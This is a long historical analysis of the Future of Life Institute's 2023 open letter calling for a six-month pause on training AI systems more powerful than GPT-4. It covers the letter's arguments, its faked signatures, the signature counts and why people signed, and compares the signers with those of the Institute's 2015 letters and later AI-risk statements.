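By 6.34 on Wednesday morning, New York time, Fortune had published an article counting more than 1,100 signers. At 12.30, Tegmark, Bengio and Emilia Javorsky of the Institute answered reporters' questions in an online session advertised by Mila (2023), Bengio's research institute in Montreal. Bengio told them that governments and other bodies needed the six months to learn how to understand and audit these systems. That evening BBC Radio 4 led its six o'clock news with the letter, according to a comment in *FLI open letter*, a discussion on the website LessWrong.

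Unlike the weapons letter, the pause letter was the Institute's own work from the first draft to the press conference, so it is much better evidence that open letters had become one of the Institute's methods.

### A standard the laboratories had failed

The letter's second sentence repeats principle 20 of the Asilomar AI Principles, the recommendation that advanced AI be planned for and managed with "commensurate care and resources". The Institute then says that "this level of planning and management is not happening" and describes an "out-of-control race" between laboratories. It thus applies a principle that was addressed to no specific group as a standard that the companies running those laboratories had failed to meet.

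The Institute used OpenAI's words in the same way. The company had recently written that "at some point" it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and that it might be important for the most advanced projects to limit how fast their use of computing power grew. The Institute replied, "We agree. That point is now." It also cited press interviews with Altman and Hassabis as proof that leading laboratories acknowledged the risks.

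This argument works well on people who have already conceded that care is needed, because the only question left is when. It also meant the Institute did not have to show that GPT-4's successor would be dangerous, and the letter contains almost no argument that it would be. A LessWrong reader who liked some of the proposals thought the letter seemed alarmist for this reason and might waste political influence.

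OpenAI could reply that it had already taken commensurate care. Its spokesperson Hannah Wong told Wired that the company had spent more than six months on GPT-4's safety and alignment after training it. Principle 20 does not define how much care is commensurate, so it could not settle whether that was enough.

The Institute also overstated the authority of the principles. In the newsletter that announced the letter, Akhil wrote that "over 5000 leading scientists" had signed the principles and that many of them now worked at the largest laboratories. Most of the signers were not AI or robotics researchers.

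The text is much more alarming than the letters of 2015. The organisers had kept superintelligence out of those, but the signers now asked whether people should "develop nonhuman minds that might eventually outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". In the same paragraph they asked whether machines should flood the media with propaganda and whether people should automate away all the jobs. The blogger thezvi complained in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* that these were different problems with different solutions, but he was sure that the Institute had combined them on purpose, since a pause in training could be a first step towards solving either. The combination must also have brought in more signers, because someone who worried only about disinformation could sign beside someone who expected extinction. Selman and Dewey had likewise signed the same letter in 2015 for different reasons.

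The most radical sentence in the letter would shift the burden of proof to developers. It says that people should develop powerful AI systems "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive" and their risks manageable. Normally a company may build a product unless someone shows that it is too dangerous, but under the Institute's rule the company would first have to show that the product was good for the world. The blogger thezvi was glad that the letter existed but thought this came close to a ban, because no new technology with wide social effects could pass such a test, and added that anyone who wanted a ban should say so.

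The Institute also wanted safety protocols that would make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", which is the standard of proof for a criminal conviction. A note gives the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as an example of "ample legal precedent" for this. But these principles are not law, and they require only that AI systems "do not pose unreasonable safety risk", which is a much lower standard.

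### How to stop at GPT-4

The proposed pause applied only to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. To train such a system, a company runs huge amounts of data through a model on thousands of specialised chips. The laboratories could keep selling and improving their existing models and do research on smaller ones. Only a few companies could afford a training run larger than GPT-4's, so the Institute needed to persuade only them.

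The letter called on laboratories and independent experts to write shared safety protocols during the pause, and on outside experts to check that everyone followed them. It also called on developers to work with governments on new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks for AI-generated material, liability for harm and public money for safety research. The Institute published more detailed policy recommendations on 12 April.

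The letter does not define "more powerful", as Kahn pointed out on the first morning. Two days later the Institute suggested measuring the total computation used in a training run, which most researchers considered a good proxy. A company can estimate this before training begins, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. But OpenAI had not published such details about GPT-4, so other companies could not tell where the limit was. A limit on computation also does not restrict improvements in methods. A researcher on LessWrong declined to sign because laboratories that could not build larger models would work harder on using their permitted computing power more efficiently, and this research seemed more dangerous.

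The pause was to be "public and verifiable", but the letter does not explain how anyone would verify it. Tegmark gave a partial answer in September, saying that few companies make the chips and that the buildings that house them use so many megawatts that "you can detect it from space". This might reveal that a company had a large computing centre, but not whether the company was using it to train a new model or to run an old one for customers.

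Some people who feared AI also opposed the pause because of its effect on competition. OpenAI seemed to be ahead, and some commenters on LessWrong thought it took safety more seriously than its rivals. If it stopped for six months while its rivals caught up, several companies might end up level and race harder. The Institute answered that six months was too short for anyone to catch up. It also believed that the companies wanted to pause but felt pressure to continue, and that a public promise by all of them would relieve that pressure.

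This answer makes the purpose of the six months harder to explain. The Institute conceded that its proposals would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and protocols that guarantee safety beyond reasonable doubt might take decades, if they are possible at all. One LessWrong reader did not want to sign because doing so might seem to promise that such protocols could be ready in half a year. Others replied that the letter's wording was "at least" six months, but on that reading the signers were asking for a pause of unknown length.

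thezvi had a better defence, which was that the pause mattered "almost entirely for its symbolic value". Laboratories that had once stopped together would find it easier to trust one another when stopping became urgent. By the same reasoning, it did not matter much that GPT-4's successor was probably not dangerous yet, because the companies would be practising.

The Institute cited the biologists' 1974 moratorium as a precedent. The biologists who proposed it did recombinant-DNA experiments themselves and could begin by stopping their own, whereas most signers of the pause letter had no large training run to stop. Vice found that nobody at OpenAI had signed.

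The letter called on governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the laboratories did not agree quickly. None of the earlier documents had asked governments to restrain AI research. Andrew Ng, a well-known machine-learning researcher, called the moratorium "a terrible idea". He argued that only governments could enforce it, and that letting them halt technologies they did not understand would set a terrible precedent. Few if any governments had a law that would have let them stop a company from training a model.

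An early version of the letter mistakenly said that GPT-5 was being trained. Wired's *In Sudden Alarm, Tech Doyens Call for a Pause on ChatGPT* quoted the signers as asking for a pause that covered "the currently-being-trained GPT-5", but Wong denied that OpenAI was training such a model. The Institute removed the phrase, and late on 29 March Wired added a note that an earlier draft of the letter had contained an error.

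Altman was still talking about the letter in mid-April, when he told an MIT audience by video that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and "won't for some time", so in that sense the letter was "sort of silly", Gizmodo reported. He also complained that it lacked "most technical nuance about where we need the pause". According to Musto (2023), he thought the era of giant models was ending anyway and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways.

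The mistake gave Altman an easy answer to the letter, which was mostly about other things. OpenAI did not promise to wait six months. If it really had no plans to train GPT-5 for some time, such a promise would have barely affected its work, and other laboratories would have found it harder to refuse.

### Sam Altman, Bill Gates and Ja Rule

Before the embargo lifted, the names at the top of the list included Altman and Bill Gates, though neither had signed. Aguirre told Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, that the Institute had removed both names and "tightened our vetting process" as soon as it learned of them. But Altman's name was back on the list after the launch, and the rapper Ja Rule also appeared to have signed. Vice also found people impersonating the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and LeCun. Xi's signature was obviously a joke, but LeCun's was easier to believe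 because he had signed the Institute's first letter in 2015.

According to LessWrong users, fake signatures appeared on the letter because the website added names automatically and someone removed fakes only after noticing them. One of these users had helped run an earlier petition, whose two organisers read every name before publishing it. This delayed signatures by an hour or two but kept many fakes out.

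The Institute then stopped displaying new signatures until its staff could check them, but it kept collecting more. In a notice on the page, it attributed the delay to "high demand" and said it had verified the names near the top directly. On 31 March it blamed the premature leak, saying that people had "maliciously" added names before it was ready to publish the letter widely. The leak cannot be the whole explanation, because Altman's name returned after the official launch.

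The false names made the list of signatories less credible, and the list was the main reason to take the letter seriously. Gorrell spoke to several people in AI who were shocked by some of the names and "didn't trust any of it" because the list was almost impossible to check. Most of the famous signatures were real, however. A Reuters reporter confirmed Musk's, for example, and Tegmark vouched for Bengio's.

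The confusion also makes the signature totals hard to interpret.

| Date | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 29 March 2023 | over 1,100 | Kahn |
| 30 March 2023 | over 1,200 | Mathews |
| 31 March 2023 | over 30,000 | Akhil |
| 5 May 2023 | 27,565 | Future of Life Institute |
| May 2023 | over 50,000 | Struckman and Kupiec |
| 3 August 2026 | 31,810 | Future of Life Institute |

The low early figures probably count the names on display, and the figures of 30,000 and 50,000 probably count everyone who had filled in the form, since it is unlikely that 29,000 people signed in one day and thousands then changed their minds. If so, the totals of 27,565 and 31,810 are the signatures that passed the checks, and the Institute rejected or never confirmed more than a third of the 50,000. In any case, the lower figures are safer because they come from the Institute's own page, and it had reason to publish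 the highest number it could defend.

The Institute also announced on 31 March that more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed, about a tenth of the 30,000 signers it claimed that day. A chief executive may run a very small company and a professor may teach any subject, so these titles are little help in judging what AI experts thought.

### Why people signed

Struckman and Kupiec, then students at MIT, surveyed people who had signed the letter. They wrote to the first hundred signers with public email addresses and to nearly all the early signers connected with MIT. They sent 143 emails, and 37 people took part, a response rate of about a quarter. They interviewed 21 of them, and the rest filled in a questionnaire. Most of those they quote were academics, and a few worked in industry.

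Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe that anyone who signed could really have expected one. Several disagreed with the text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Another signer, who wished to remain anonymous, had not read the whole letter.

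People signed the letter because they thought AI companies were moving too fast and wanted someone to notice. Some hoped to influence the companies. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist at the University of British Columbia, thought the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious". Others, including the roboticist Alan Winfield, hoped to influence governments. Winfield expected regulators, rather than signatures, to make a difference. Baeza-Yates thought the letter might have a "public impact" despite its faults because its signers were so well known.

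A large majority did not expect the catastrophes that parts of the letter describe. They were more worried about disinformation, fraud, unemployment, the power of a few companies, and the badly paid workers who label data for AI systems. "Doomsday is not upon us," said Vardi, who wanted to deal with the dangers already present. One exception was James Koppel, a software researcher, who argued that nobody should build more powerful AI if it had even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity.

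Thirty-seven people are a small sample, and signers with doubts may have been especially keen to explain themselves. Most of the interviews also took place in late April and early May, when critics had been attacking the letter for weeks and no laboratory had paused. By then it was more comfortable for signers to say they had never expected a pause.

The reservations that Struckman and Kupiec heard were not all hindsight, because some signers had similar ones on the first day. Peter Stone of the University of Texas, who chaired the One Hundred Year Study on AI, told Wired that he did not agree with everything in the letter and was not personally concerned about existential dangers. He wanted people to get some experience of GPT-4 before anyone raced to build the next model. Emad Mostaque, the head of Stability AI, wrote on Twitter that he did not think a six-month pause was the best idea.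 Ken Holstein of Carnegie Mellon University withdrew his name a day after signing.

The organisers had not expected the laboratories to stop either. In September 2023 Tegmark told Albergotti that he was "never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause" (*Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, 2023). He thought many people were anxious about AI but kept quiet for fear of looking like "Luddite scaremongers". He mainly wanted to "legitimize" the discussion and make people feel safe asking whether to slow down. Tallinn said that month that the letter was similarly meant to let the world know that more and more experts were afraid.

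This is the common-knowledge argument for open letters, and it fits Tegmark's earlier wish to have AI safety taken seriously. It was also convenient once the six months had passed without a pause. On 31 March the Institute had said that "the central hope" was for the companies to stop racing and coordinate. Tegmark could have hoped for this without expecting it, so he was not necessarily misrepresenting his earlier views. But readers of the letter in March had no reason to think that its main request was secondary.

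The signatures are therefore poor evidence of support for a pause. The people who signed the Institute's January 2015 letter had very different fears, but they sincerely agreed to its modest request. The 2023 request was ambitious, and many people signed without agreeing to it because they wanted to send a more general warning. The letter did send that warning, but its signatories would have given a politician dozens of different answers about what to do next.

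### Six months later

No major laboratory announced a pause. A spokesperson for Anthropic told Fortune that it was helpful for people to debate different approaches to safety, and referred the magazine to an old blog post. That autumn, Gizmodo (2023) wrote that AI development had sped up since March and that the supposed pause had been "more like a firing gun". Reiner thought that companies had slowed down somewhat, but admitted that no one could know how fast they would have gone without the letter.

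Discussion of AI changed after the letter. The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), published on 21 September, listed what had happened since. The European Union had strengthened its draft AI law, the US Congress had held hearings on large-scale risks, the White House had called emergency meetings, and polls showed that Americans preferred a slowdown. Britain was preparing a summit on AI safety for November. Tegmark considered the letter a success because the dangers of AI had become a mainstream concern, according to The Decoder's *MIT professor behind famous AI pause letter*.

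The letter deserves only part of the credit. European officials had started on their law before the boom in chatbots, and millions of people had tried ChatGPT. In the letter's first week, the Institute pointed to a complaint in which the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. But the Center's president, Marc Rotenberg, had signed the letter, and his organisation was already planning the complaint when the letter came out. The Institute's better example was UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, which by the Institute's account used the letter to urge governments to act faster on UNESCO's AI ethics principles.

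Altman and Hassabis had not signed the pause letter, but in May they signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) called the sentence "threadbare" and noted that it left out any concrete action that could limit the AI leaders' options. The research-priorities letter had the same omission. The statement suggests Tegmark was right about the stigma, since the head of OpenAI could now talk about human extinction without looking like a crank.

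The signers disagreed about how much they had achieved by September. Russell returned to the joke about aliens that he had used with Hawking in 2014, writing that humanity had answered the aliens' message with an out-of-office reply but, after the pause letter, had gone back to the office and read the email. Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University and a frequent critic of the AI industry, saw "a lot of talk, and lots of photo opportunities" but no new laws, and no major company that had promised to disclose what data it trained its models on.

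Albergotti asked Tegmark whether the world needed another letter soon. Tegmark replied that the ideas were already there and that politicians now had to act. The Institute's next open letter is dated 25 October, about a month later. The Institute wrote it with the youth group Encode Justice, and it called for three US policies on AI.

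## Who signed again in 2023 and who did not

### Eighteen out of 86

In the Future of Life Institute's PDF copy of the pause letter, dated 5 May 2023, the first five signers are Bengio, Russell, Selman, Musk and Wozniak. All five had signed the research-priorities letter of January 2015, and the Institute had displayed their names then too. Anyone who remembered the first letter and saw these names could easily have concluded that the same experts were now giving a sterner warning.

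Most of the 86 prominent signatories the Future of Life Institute displayed on the 2015 letter did not sign the pause letter, but at least 18 of them (21%) did. Besides the first five, the PDF lists Tallinn, Soares, Vardi and Yampolskiy, the Oxford machine-learning professor Michael Osborne, the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price, the AI researchers Steve Omohundro and Nick Hay, and Grady Booch, a software engineer at IBM. *List of Signatories in the Letter*, an unofficial copy of the signatures from the letter's first days, adds four more: Alan Mackworth, a former president of AAAI; Ramon López de Mántaras, a Spanish AI researcher; Anders Sandberg of Bostrom's institute; and the writer George Dvorsky.

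The PDF displays 111 names, so about seven in eight of the people the Institute featured in 2023 had not been among the 86. The newcomers included the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang, and John Hopfield of Princeton, who invented an early kind of neural network. The Institute put the returning signatories where readers would look first.

The total for the weapons letter is similar. Ecohustler's *Slaughterbots* reprints the letter with the 63 names that the Institute displayed, 46 of them AI and robotics researchers and 17 "other endorsers". Twelve of the 63 signed the pause letter. Six were researchers: Russell, Bengio, Selman, López de Mántaras, the French roboticist Raja Chatila and Ernest Davis of New York University. The other six were among the 17 endorsers. Two of them, Tegmark and Aguirre, helped to run the Institute and could be expected to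 sign. Even without them, four of the remaining 15 endorsers signed, about twice the rate of the researchers, on whose authority the weapons letter had depended.

The Institute had displayed the names of 23 people on both of its 2015 letters, and seven of them signed in 2023. That rate is slightly higher than for either letter alone, but with such small numbers the difference may be due to chance.

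The table also counts signatures on the extinction statement of May 2023, from the Center for AI Safety's list. All the counts are minimums.

| Signers displayed in 2015 | People | Signed the pause letter | Signed the extinction statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research-priorities letter | 86 | 18 | 26 |
| Of these, at Google, Microsoft or Facebook in 2015 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| Of these, working elsewhere in 2015 | 70 | 18 | 18 |
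| Weapons letter | 63 | 12 | 13 |
| Of these, AI and robotics researchers | 46 | 6 | 8 |
| Of these, other endorsers | 17 | 6 | 5 |

### How far to trust the count

The pause letter had 27,565 signatures when the Institute made the PDF, but the unofficial copy lists only 1,377. A less famous member of the 86 could have signed in April 2023 without appearing in either document. This is much less likely for someone like Hassabis, because the Institute would surely have displayed his name.

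The Institute chose which names to display and left out some notable signers. For example, CSER's *Researchers Urge UN to Ban Autonomous Weapons* (2015) says that Price signed the weapons letter, but he is not one of the 63 displayed. The comparison therefore covers only the displayed signers, and the thousands of others may have signed again in 2023 at a different rate.

Some of the earlier signatories who did not sign in 2023 had died. Hawking, who signed both 2015 letters, died in 2018, and Nils Nilsson, a former AAAI president who signed the weapons letter, died in 2019. Excluding those who had died barely changes the percentages.

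The unofficial copy also has errors. Several professors appear twice, and Elias Sundqvist is listed as "Retired Senator", a description that evidently belongs to Timothy Wirth, a former senator about 300 places higher. None of the 18 matches looks doubtful, although a few rely more on the name than the job. Hay was a doctoral student at Berkeley in 2015 and the co-founder of a company in 2023, and Yampolskiy is listed only as "Professor". The weakest match is on the weapons letter, where Susan Holden Martin gave her affiliation as the Lifeboat Foundation, while someone of the same name gave the Mars Society in 2023.

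The evidence for the Asilomar Principles is limited to individual cases. Musk, Yampolskiy and the law lecturer Kay Firth-Butterfield signed both the principles and the pause letter. Hassabis, Rossi, Weld and Walsh signed the principles but appear on neither copy of the pause letter's signature list. Walsh's absence is striking because he had helped launch the weapons letter, the company founders' letter to the UN and the 2018 pledge.

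### What the returning signers wanted

In 2015 the returning signers had asked for more research. When the pause letter's six months ran out, four of them commented on it in the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), and none of the four asked there for another pause. Bengio called the public's alarm "the correct reaction" and wanted lawmakers to keep acting swiftly. Wozniak was worried about "horrible people" using AI for evil and wanted rules that held its creators responsible for harm. Tallinn said that people, and increasingly the experts, wanted regulation "even more than I realized". Russell hoped that governments had not woken up too late.

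Selman changed the most, at least in what he was willing to sign. In 2015 he played down the idea of an AI takeover, but in 2023 he signed the pause letter and then the extinction statement. His name is not in the unofficial copy of the first signatures, so he probably signed the pause letter a little later than the others, but by May the Institute listed him third.

### Sixteen employees and no signatures

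When the 86 signed in January 2015, 16 of them worked for Google (which already owned DeepMind), Microsoft or Facebook. The 16 included DeepMind's three founders, Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman. Hinton, Norvig and Ilya Sutskever worked elsewhere in Google, Horvitz was at Microsoft and LeCun was at Facebook. The other eight, such as Tom Schaul and Laurent Orseau of DeepMind, were less well known.

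None of the 16 appears on either copy of the pause letter's signatures. If employers had made no difference, one would expect about three of them to have signed. The chance that all 18 returning signers would come from the other 70 people is about 1.5% (the number of ways to choose 18 people from 70, divided by the number of ways to choose 18 from 86). This figure is rough, because the lists are incomplete and the result depends somewhat on which companies one includes. For example, adding IBM to the three companies would bring in Booch, who signed. Even so, it would be a surprising coincidence for none of the 16 to have signed if employers had made no difference.

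The pause letter was aimed at companies like these. The Future of Life Institute said it was addressing only "a very small pool" of developers. This made the request look moderate to a professor in Barcelona, who could sign and go on working as before, but the head of DeepMind was being asked to stop his own work.

The companies apparently did not forbid their staff to sign, or did not do so effectively. Three DeepMind research scientists, Krakovna, Zachary Kenton and Ramana Kumar, were on the list from the first days and gave their employer's name. Of the three, only Krakovna had co-founded the Institute. The unofficial copy also lists more than a dozen people from Google, Microsoft and Meta (formerly Facebook), many of them software engineers. Still, the NZ Herald noted that the letter had few signatures from the leading laboratories.

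Rank probably affected who signed more than permission did. Nobody would have expected Kenton's signature to halt work at DeepMind, but journalists would have taken Hassabis's as a promise and repeatedly asked whether he was keeping it. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had not commented on the letter when Fortune (2023) reported its release.

Some of the 16 had also changed jobs. Sutskever had left Google to help found OpenAI, where he was chief scientist, so signing would have meant asking his own company to stop its most important project. Suleyman was running a new AI company, Inflection. Norvig had moved from industry to academia and described himself on the extinction statement as an education fellow at Stanford. But most of the earlier signers who worked for AI companies in 2023 had already worked for one in 2015, when the Institute's request did not require their employers to give anything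 up.

The employees also account for less than a quarter of the absences. Of the 68 people who did not sign again, 52 had worked elsewhere in 2015, many of them at universities. Most of those 52 must have been absent for some other reason, perhaps only that they never saw the invitation in the short time before the launch.

### The missing in their own words

Hinton's reasons for not signing concerned both his employer and the pause itself. He left Google in May 2023 and told the New York Times that he had not wanted to criticise the company, or others, in public until he had resigned. He could have endorsed a pause once he left, but he told Reuters that a halt was unrealistic, even though he thought the danger was urgent.

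Someone forged LeCun's name on the 2023 letter. He wrote on Twitter that he had not signed it and disagreed with its premise. He had signed the 2015 letter, but it did not commit him to that premise.

Horvitz said in an interview that he respected the signers but would rather see more research, and even faster research, than a six-month pause. He doubted that a pause was feasible or that six months would make much difference. His position was still close to what he had signed in 2015, but the Institute's had changed.

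Yudkowsky declined to sign for the opposite reason. He wrote in *Time* that the letter understated the danger and asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs. Greater fear of AI did not necessarily make people more likely to sign. The 86 include five people from MIRI and five from Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, the two organisations most concerned with superintelligence. Of these ten, only Soares and Sandberg signed the pause letter, about the same rate as for the 86 as a whole.

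### Whose work would stop

The most natural explanation for the absences is that the request had changed. The 2015 letter recommended research, while the 2023 letter asked companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Someone could consistently support the first and oppose the second.

But the 2015 signers had not objected to prohibitions in general. Six of the 16 company employees, Hassabis, Suleyman, Hinton, Norvig, Horvitz and LeCun, are among the displayed signers of the weapons letter, which called for a ban on autonomous weapons. An earlier copy from Portside lists five of the six among its first 12 researchers. Such a ban is at least as drastic as a six-month pause, and it would be permanent. However, it would mainly have restricted armies and arms manufacturers rather than companies like DeepMind, which was not planning to sell such weapons.

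The extinction statement gives better evidence of why the company employees did not sign the pause letter, because it came only two months later and did not ask anyone to stop. Eight of the 16 signed it: Hassabis, Legg, Suleyman, Hinton, Norvig, Sutskever, Horvitz and Schaul. These eight probably did not refuse the pause letter because they thought the danger imaginary or because they avoided public letters about their own industry.

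Of the 70 people who had worked elsewhere, 18 signed the pause letter and 18 signed the extinction statement, so the request seems to have made no difference to the total. Nine signed both, including Bengio, Russell, Tallinn and Price. The nine who signed only the extinction statement included the astronomer Martin Rees, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, the philosopher Toby Ord, Yudkowsky, and Paul Christiano, who by then directed an AI safety research centre. Musk and Wozniak were among the nine who apparently signed only the pause letter.

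Removing the halt brought in half of the company employees but produced no net gain among anyone else. I give this more weight than anything the absentees said about their motives. It suggests that the halt and the employer were largely one explanation, because the halt deterred chiefly people whose own companies would have had to carry it out.

The same figures have other possible explanations. By late May, two months of public argument had made it more respectable to talk about extinction, partly because of the pause letter, so someone who held back in March might have signed either text in May. The heads of rival companies may also have found it easier to sign together. Four of the eight had left the companies that employed them in 2015 and were not at either of the other two. Hinton and Norvig had gone to universities, and Suleyman and Sutskever to newer laboratories.

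People who believe that building powerful AI is worth the risk are more likely to work for a company that builds it, and they would probably oppose a pause wherever they worked. The pattern of signatures therefore does not show that those who did not sign again were protecting their salaries. Hinton, for one, remained sceptical of a pause after he left Google.

### Nineteen presidents

Some of the missing signers signed a different letter. In April 2023, AAAI published an open letter from 19 of its current, former and incoming presidents. Seven of them were among the 86: Rossi (then president), Selman, Thomas Dietterich, Henry Kautz, Horvitz, Mackworth and Tom Mitchell. Three others, Barbara Grosz, Martha Pollack and Ronald Brachman, had been among the displayed signers of the weapons letter. In all, the Institute had displayed ten of the 19 as signers in 2015, and it had given an eleventh,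 Manuela Veloso, one of its first research grants.

The presidents wrote that they wanted to offer "a balanced perspective". They began with the benefits of AI, including its use in cancer screening and the hundreds of thousands of protein structures it had recently revealed. They then warned of errors, biased recommendations, threats to privacy, new tools for "bad actors" and effects on jobs. They did not mention extinction, superintelligence or the pause letter.

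Their requests were also milder. They wanted technology companies to give university researchers access to their models and to be open about their work on safety and fairness. They wanted governments to pay for research on large models and to "insightfully regulate applications". They disagreed with the Institute about regulating applications. A rule about applications takes effect when a hospital uses a model to read scans or a bank uses one to judge borrowers. The Institute wanted to act before the model existed, which makes sense only if the model itself may be dangerous, however its owners intend to use it.

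The AAAI presidents' letter makes requests much closer to those of the Institute's January 2015 letter than the pause letter does. Both recommend more research across several disciplines, both start with the benefits of AI, and a Microsoft researcher could comfortably sign either. The presidents went somewhat further than the 2015 signers by naming particular harms and asking companies to open up their models. But a 2015 signer whose views had not changed would have found the presidents' letter easier to sign than the pause letter.

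Selman and Mackworth signed both letters, and there is no contradiction in wanting a short halt as well as a long programme of research. The other five presidents from the 86 signed only AAAI's letter. They included Rossi, AAAI's president in 2023, and Dietterich, its president in January 2015. The Institute had listed both among its first five names in 2015, as proof that the leaders of the field supported it.

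The two chairs of AAAI's 2009 panel, whose work the Institute had cited in its first letter, also split over the pause letter. Selman signed it and Horvitz did not. But both signed the presidents' letter and, in May, the extinction statement. They seem to have disagreed more about whether stopping would help than about how serious the danger was.

### Musk on the other side

Several signers' circumstances had changed by the time the Institute published its 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a conditional ban. Wozniak signed again, according to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. Hinton, who had left Google more than two years earlier, also signed.

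Futurism pointed out that Musk's name was missing. He had signed the research-priorities letter, the weapons letter, the Asilomar Principles and the pause letter, but he now had his own large AI laboratory, xAI. Suleyman, who had signed both 2015 letters and now led AI at Microsoft, was missing too. Russell had tried to make the request sound easier to accept by saying it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

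## How far the earlier letters explain the 2023 response

### What eight years of letters could have given the Institute

Some people who signed the earlier letters also signed the pause letter in 2023, so the Institute had kept some of its early supporters. This does not show that the pause letter would have done worse without them. Crediting the earlier letters would require identifying something they gave the Institute that a new organisation would have lacked, and finding evidence that it mattered in 2023.

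The best case for the letters' influence is that no other organisation could have turned two weeks of alarm about GPT-4 into a worldwide argument. By 2023 the Institute knew many prominent researchers who would answer its emails quickly because they had signed for it before or taken its grants. It had a system for collecting names, and it could quote the Asilomar Principles, which many people in the field had already accepted. Reporters and officials knew its record, so they would treat a new letter from it as news.

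The most plausible way the earlier letters helped in 2023 is through the contacts they gave the Institute. More than 1,100 people agreed in less than two weeks to support a request to halt the industry's most important work, and busy professors answer such requests faster when they come from people they know. But most of the prominent signatories of 2023 were newcomers, so the Institute must also have been good at reaching strangers, either directly or through mutual friends.

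The Future of Life Institute's experience of collecting signatures does not help explain the 2023 response. The Institute had handled tens of thousands of signatures since 2015, but its system worked badly and still let someone add Altman's name. On 31 March it announced, "We have now improved our process", which suggests it was still learning. Besides, any campaign can put a form on a website.

The pause letter took its second sentence from the Asilomar Principles, but it is hard to find anyone whom the Principles persuaded. In its FAQ about the letter, the Institute answered the question "Have we really done something like this before?" by citing the biologists' conference of 1975, and did not mention its own of 2017. The biologists were the better precedent because they had stopped work. Six months later, when Tegmark explained to Albergotti at some length how governments should control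 AI, he compared it to drug approval, biosafety laboratories and nuclear materials, but did not mention the Principles either.

### How reporters and officials used the letter

If the Institute's record had mattered to the press, reporters would probably have mentioned it. Albergotti's introduction to the interview attributed the call for a pause to Musk, Wozniak and "other tech luminaries", and described the Institute as a body "which aims to protect humanity from an AI apocalypse", but did not mention the earlier letters. In May 2023 Fortune identified "That A.I. Open Letter" as the one Musk and Wozniak had signed, without naming the Institute. Kahn's headline on the first morning had also led with those two men.

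Judging from these few articles, reporters seem to have cared much more about the signers than the organiser. The earlier letters may still have helped indirectly, because Musk and Wozniak had signed them. The Institute's contacts brought in well-known signers, who drew coverage whether or not readers had heard of the Institute.

By 2025 the press treated the Institute as an organisation with a track record. Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025) identified the group behind the new petition as the one that had circulated a "widely publicized letter" in March 2023. So the pause letter gave the Institute a reputation that its three earlier documents do not seem to have given it, at least among general reporters.

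Officials also used the letter for their own purposes. UNESCO used it to promote a recommendation on AI ethics that its member states had adopted in 2021. In April, a dozen members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI law responded with their own open letter. They found some of the Institute's statements alarmist but agreed that very powerful AI needed political attention, and they asked the American and European leaders to convene a summit.

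UNESCO and the parliamentarians both treated the pause letter as a sign that many informed people were worried, but neither adopted its main request. To see it that way, they needed impressive signatories and a week of headlines. It made little difference who had gathered the signatures or how often that group had done so before.

### Scarce skills and small conferences

In *Activism by the AI Community*, Belfield (2020) surveyed six years of campaigns by researchers, students, campaigners and technology workers, and proposed a theory of why appeals by AI researchers succeed. Belfield worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, an ally of the Institute, and so was sympathetic to some of these campaigns. He describes the Institute as "a coordinator of international Open Letters" and counts it, with company mailing lists and chat rooms, among the structures that helped people in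 AI act together.

Belfield gave two explanations for their successes. The first uses the political science concept of an epistemic community, a network of experts who share beliefs about how their subject works, standards for judging evidence, and a policy goal. Scientists and strategists who worked on nuclear weapons formed one before the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Such experts are most persuasive when the issue is uncertain and prominent, they have access to decision-makers, officials have not yet settled on a policy, and the experts are more united than their opponents. Belfield thought AI researchers were fairly united, partly because they attended the same few conferences and published on the same free websites.

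The other explanation was bargaining power. An employer has to listen to workers it cannot easily replace, and in 2018 AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn between $300,000 and $500,000 a year. Estimates of how many such specialists existed ranged from about 22,400 to 300,000, but high salaries suggested that companies could not find enough of them. They also seemed more willing to leave than other technology workers. In a small British survey, 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they felt might harm society, compared with 5% of technology workers in general. Hassabis himself had told researchers to vote with their feet, since "there aren't enough researchers to go around".

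The clearest successes Belfield describes are cases in which the signers could withhold their work or cooperation. In April 2018, 3,000 Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, the company's work for the US Defense Department, and in June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. That spring, 50 researchers also promised to boycott KAIST, a South Korean university, because they believed that one of its centres was working on autonomous weapons with an arms company. KAIST soon said that it would not work on such weapons. The signers of the 2015 weapons letter had no similar leverage over governments, and Belfield acknowledged that the campaign had not won a ban.

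The pause letter fits this theory poorly. Its demand was addressed to companies that depended on scarce researchers, but most of the researchers who signed worked elsewhere, so they could not go on strike at those companies. Researchers were not very united either. Belfield had warned that the field might become less cohesive as it gained members who had not "been to the same small academic conferences", and in April 2023 AAAI's presidents published a milder letter.

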